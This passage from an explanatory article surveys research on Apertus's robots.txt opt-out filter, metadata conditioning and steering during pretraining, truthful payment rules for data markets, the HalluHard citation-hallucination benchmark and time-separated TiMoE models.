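The developers of Apertus applied the filter on a much larger scale. Their models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40% of them from languages other than English. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, cite the opt-out study in their account of the filter, which worked as follows:

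1. The team ranked web domains by the amount of text they contributed to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and selected the top million English and the top million non-English domains.
2. It retrieved the robots.txt file of every selected domain that was still online, as of January 2025.
3. It checked each file for blocks against the AI crawlers listed in Appendix B of the report.
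4. It removed the blocked domains' text from all its datasets, over the whole period from 2013 to 2024.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. If a robots.txt file was unavailable, the team treated the site's text as usable, so the owner of a website that has since closed has no way to opt out. The team did not check smaller domains outside the top two million.

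Apertus has a second safeguard, which also helps with republished copies. Its training used a variant of the Goldfish objective, which left about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens out of the loss. The model never learns to predict those tokens where they occur, so it has trouble reproducing a passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this largely prevented verbatim recall, even of passages that occurred 128 times in the training data.

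The opt-out study's seven authors all worked on Apertus, including the project's three leads, Bosselut, Jaggi and Schlag. Sabolčec belonged to the core team of 17, as did Messmer, Fan's co-author on mixtures of experts. The report lists Fan, a member of the pretraining team, among the contributors, along with Matin Ansaripour and Ayush Kumar Tarun, the study's other two authors. Names within each group are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't reflect how much each person did. The filter is the clearest link between Fan's research and the models.

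The Apertus release includes no counterpart trained in the same way on unfiltered data, so the DCG at 70 billion parameters has not been measured. The reason is probably the compute required. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a counterpart to the larger model would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 7,000 times as many as one of the study's runs on 100 billion tokens. Restoring opted-out text near the end of training, as the study did, would take less compute.

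The missing comparison also makes it hard to interpret criticism of Apertus. Some users called it "unusable" within weeks of its release, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an article by Ibrahim (2026) for the news site Swissinfo. By September 2026 people had downloaded the models more than four million times, but weaknesses on key tasks still made them less competitive. The filter may have contributed to those weaknesses, but so may the broad range of languages, the models' size or the later stages of training.

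The current version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS. It extends the original models' training by 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, and accepts images and audio as well as text. The team gave extra weight to high-quality data on health, education and justice, according to a presentation by Lavrovsky (2026). The opt-out study found its clearest gap in health, and EPFL researchers have used Apertus as a base for medical language models, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

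The developers' promise about opt-outs has become more cautious. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative said on its website, without qualification, that the model "respects opt-outs". In the model card for the new version, Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the developers promise to respect them, even retroactively, "where possible". The card gives no cut-off date for the opt-outs and leaves further details of the training to a technical report. The date matters because opt-outs that sites added after January 2025 had no effect on the original Apertus.

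## Metadata, payment for data, and tests of factual reliability

Developers who respect opt-outs have less text to train on. They can try to train models that learn more from the remaining pages, or pay owners to make withdrawn pages available again. Fan worked on both approaches in 2025. In 2026, Fan worked on a test of whether the sources a finished model cites support its statements.

### Adding metadata to the training text

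A crawler has the address of every page it collects, but most pretraining uses only the text. Metadata conditioning gives the model this kind of information along with the text. For an invented encyclopedia page about tides, the model receives a start-of-document marker, a marker that opens the metadata, the metadata, a closing marker and then the text, "On most coasts the sea rises and falls twice a day …". The table shows what could go between the two metadata markers.

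| Kind of metadata | Example for the page on tides |
|---|---|
| Web address (URL) | encyclopedia.example/oceans/tides |
| Coarse quality score | 4 |
| Fine quality score | 38 |
| Coarse topic and format | Science & Tech., Knowledge Article |
| Fine topic and format | ocean tides, encyclopedia entry |

The quality scores come from the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value from 0 to 5. Each coarse label pairs one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. A language model writes the fine labels without a fixed list of categories.

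The loss is the usual one, except that each probability also depends on the metadata m: p(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The model can use m to predict the text, but it isn't trained to predict m. About 10% of examples have empty metadata, so that the model also learns to handle plain text.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to test URLs and the two coarse kinds of label. Only URLs sped up training. When each test question followed five solved examples, the URL model averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks and the standard model averaged 46.7. The URL model matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens, 40% fewer. Scores rise slowly late in training, so a lead of about one point can equal the gain from 40 billion tokens.

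Without the solved examples, the URL model's lead shrank to 0.2 points. Fan and colleagues also tested an earlier method by Tianyu Gao and colleagues, which uses metadata for the first 90% of training and plain text for the rest. Gao's group had reported a 33% speedup, but in Fan's experiments the method scored no higher than standard training. Differences in data, models or test software may explain the discrepancy.

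### Finer labels and a different position

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) revised the conclusion that only URLs speed up training. Using the same model size and amount of data, they found that finer-grained quality scores and topic and format labels also helped. They also tried putting the metadata after the text, where it can't help the model predict the document. They therefore included the metadata in the loss, so that the model learned to predict it from the text.

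The table gives the average benchmark score for each position. Standard training scored 46.7.

| Metadata | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| URL | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | 47.3 |

When placed before the text, fine quality scores saved 40% of the tokens, as URLs did, and fine topic and format labels saved 20%. When metadata came after the text, the best saving was 20%, from either fine topic and format labels or coarse quality scores. Fine quality scores helped little there, although the model learned to predict them accurately. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model learned this task at the expense of others. Small classifiers that they trained on its internal representations identified a document's topic less well than classifiers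 trained on those of a model that had learned from coarse scores.

The researchers conclude that metadata placed before the text help only if they are fine-grained. But the number of categories can't be the whole explanation, because the fine quality score runs only from 25 to 50 and so has at most 26 values, while the coarse topic and format labels have 576 combinations and didn't help. Part of the gain didn't require metadata, since placing five new, meaningless tokens before every text raised the average to 47.1. The model's attention to these tokens differed between good and poor documents, so it had apparently learned something about quality without metadata.

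A model trained with only the domain of each URL, such as the name of an encyclopedia's site, scored 47.2, and one trained with only the rest of the address after the domain scored 46.9. Using only the opening "https" gave a score of 46.6, no better than standard training, although the model directed much of its attention there. The last part of an address often summarizes the page, so the model can copy words from it. Training with that part lowered the loss almost as fast as training with the full URL, but improved benchmark results much less.

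Combining useful kinds of metadata brought no further gain. A model given both the URL and the fine quality score learned faster at first but finished with about the same performance as a model trained the standard way.

The smaller differences are weak evidence. The researchers averaged three runs for each configuration that beat standard training, but the standard model's scores are identical to those in the earlier paper, which suggests that both papers used the same single run as their baseline. The full-point gain from adding the URL is more convincing than the 0.4-point gain from placing coarse quality scores after the text. Both papers used one English dataset and one small model size, and neither tested whether the savings continue at the scale of Apertus.

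### Steering a finished model

Coarse topic and format labels didn't speed up training, but they were effective for steering the output. To steer a model, a program computes its scores for the next token twice, once with the metadata, s(m), and once without, s(∅). It then uses

s(∅) + γ · (s(m) − s(∅)).

With γ = 0 the metadata have no effect, with γ = 1 they have their normal effect, and higher values exaggerate it. Fan and colleagues set γ to 1.5 and had GPT-4o rate the continuations from 1 to 10. A label for health articles raised the average rating from 8.01 to 9.07, and one for history articles raised it from 5.35 to 7.15. The URLs of suitable websites raised ratings less, from 8.19 to 8.70 for health and from 5.70 to 6.73 for history. The health label did not improve ratings for a model trained without metadata.

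Steering can also make the model say false things. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 2, the model added "of his taste in makeup" to a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated.

### Turning a valuation into a price

Data valuation methods estimate how much each dataset contributes to a model. The leave-one-out method trains the model with and without a seller's data and takes the difference in performance. The Shapley value averages the seller's contribution over all possible groups of other sellers. Either number could serve as a price, but Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, showed that both give sellers a reason to misreport their costs. (They later renamed the paper *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*)

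In their market, each seller j reports a cost factor ĉⱼ, which may cover the work of preparing the data or the loss of privacy. A platform then chooses the amounts w that maximize the buyer's benefit minus the reported costs, v(w) − Σ ĉⱼ fⱼ(w), where fⱼ measures how much seller j shares. Each seller's profit is the payment minus the true cost.

This two-seller example is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. A and B sell interchangeable text, and supplying w units actually costs each of them w², a cost factor of 1. A total of s units is worth 12s − s² to the buyer. B reports its cost factor truthfully. A can do the same or claim a factor of 2.

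| | A reports 1 (true) | A reports 2 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Units bought from A and from B | 2 and 2 | 1.2 and 2.4 |
| Buyer's benefit | 32 | 30.24 |
| A's true cost | 4 | 1.44 |
| Leave-one-out payment to A | 5 | 3.24 |
| A's profit from that payment | 1 | 1.80 |
| Myerson payment to A | 10 | 6.48 |
| A's profit from that payment | 6 | 5.04 |
| Benefit minus both sellers' true costs | 24 | 23.04 |

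Without A, the platform would buy 3 units from B, for a benefit of 27. The leave-one-out payment for an honest report is therefore 32 − 27 = 5. When A exaggerates its cost, the platform buys less from A and more from B. B's extra text keeps the buyer's benefit high, and that benefit counts toward A's payment under the leave-one-out formula. A's payment falls by 1.76 but its true cost falls by 2.56, so A gains while the market as a whole loses. With Shapley payments, A would instead gain very slightly in this example by understating its cost.

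Fan and colleagues propose a rule that the economist Roger Myerson developed for auctions:

P = ĉ · f(ĉ) + ∫ f(u) du, with the integral running from ĉ to infinity.

The first term refunds the reported cost. The second is a bonus that depends on how much the platform would have bought from the seller at every higher cost. If A reports its true cost, the two terms are 4 and 6, and its profit is 6. Reporting 2 reduces that profit to 5.04, and reporting 0.5 reduces it to 4.50, so A earns the most by reporting its true cost.

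Fan and colleagues proved that no smaller payment can both make honesty the best choice and protect sellers from a loss. Still, an honest seller A receives twice as much as under leave-one-out, so a buyer who cares only about what it pays may prefer a rule that encourages false reports.

The paper's first simulation had one buyer and three sellers. A seller whose true cost factor was 5 did best by reporting 8 under Shapley payments and 9 under leave-one-out (the paper also gives the leave-one-out figure as 6). The calculated efficiency losses were only 8% and 2%, respectively. A second simulation, of a market for pretraining text, used randomly chosen values, so the theory has not yet been tested on real transactions.

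Several of the assumptions might not hold in a real data market. The platform has to know how much each buyer benefits, but AI companies have reasons to keep that secret. If the buyers' benefits are private too, no payment rule can simultaneously guarantee honest reports, voluntary participation, an efficient outcome and no outside subsidy. The guarantee that buyers won't lose money also requires datasets to overlap in value, so it can fail when two datasets are useful only in combination. Even the easier way to calculate the payments requires retraining the model without each seller's data in turn, which would take a great deal of computation with thousands of websites.

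Sellers can also cheat in ways the model leaves out. According to *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026), they can raise some valuations by duplicating data or discarding part of it. It proposes valuing data with information that sellers don't have, such as a hidden test set. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) modifies the Shapley value to counter participants who misreport their data.

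*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) compares 12 common ways to fill in missing entries and finds that leave-one-out and Shapley valuations are unstable across them, so a buyer who controls this step could also push prices down. Myerson payments would remove the incentive to lie about costs, but they would still depend on a disputed measure of benefit.

### Checking answers against their sources

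Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested whether language models back up their statements with real sources. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge then checks the claims in four steps:

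1. It extracts individual claims together with their citations.
2. It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds.
3. It opens the most promising pages and PDFs and selects the relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

For programming, the judge marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The overall average therefore mixes a percentage of claims with a percentage of answers. The table gives hallucination rates for some of the tested models.

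| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
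| DeepSeek-Reasoner (V3.2) | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.7 Thinking | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

The newest model tested, GLM-4.7, came out on 22 December 2025, and the paper followed in February 2026, so the tests ended between those dates. The paper's rates describe an earlier generation of models than the one now in use.

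A hallucination rate of 84% can include true statements with bad citations, so it isn't the share of claims that were false. Under its instructions for legal claims, which resemble those for research and medicine, the judge must reject a citation with a single wrong detail, such as the year, and a claim that the source supports only in part. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was real, and on 87.9% about whether it supported the claim.

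Web search made invented sources much less common. On research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It was less effective at preventing claims that went beyond their source, which GPT-5.2 Thinking still made 51.6% of the time. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

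Errors became more common in later turns, except in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to become narrower and easier to answer correctly. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes.

In a separate test of 350 short questions, models often declined to answer those about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented, but guessed when asked about obscure real ones. The training data may have contained a few traces of an obscure paper, enough to lead a model to guess.

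### Answers that fit the date

An answer can also be wrong because it was true in a different year. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six separate models of 480 million parameters, each on web pages crawled in a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. Each is a complete model, unlike the experts inside an ordinary mixture of experts, and the system averages their predictions. For a question about 2018, it leaves out the models trained on later periods. On a new benchmark of about 10,000 dated questions, this reduced errors that drew on future knowledge by up to 15%, according to the paper. However, the system averaged 49.6% on eight general benchmarks, compared with 52.5% for one model trained on all the text. The separation by date is imperfect. A page crawled in 2020 may have been written years earlier, so the newer models also learn old facts. And because the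 first period covers both 2013 and 2014, an answer about 2013 can still draw on text from the following year.
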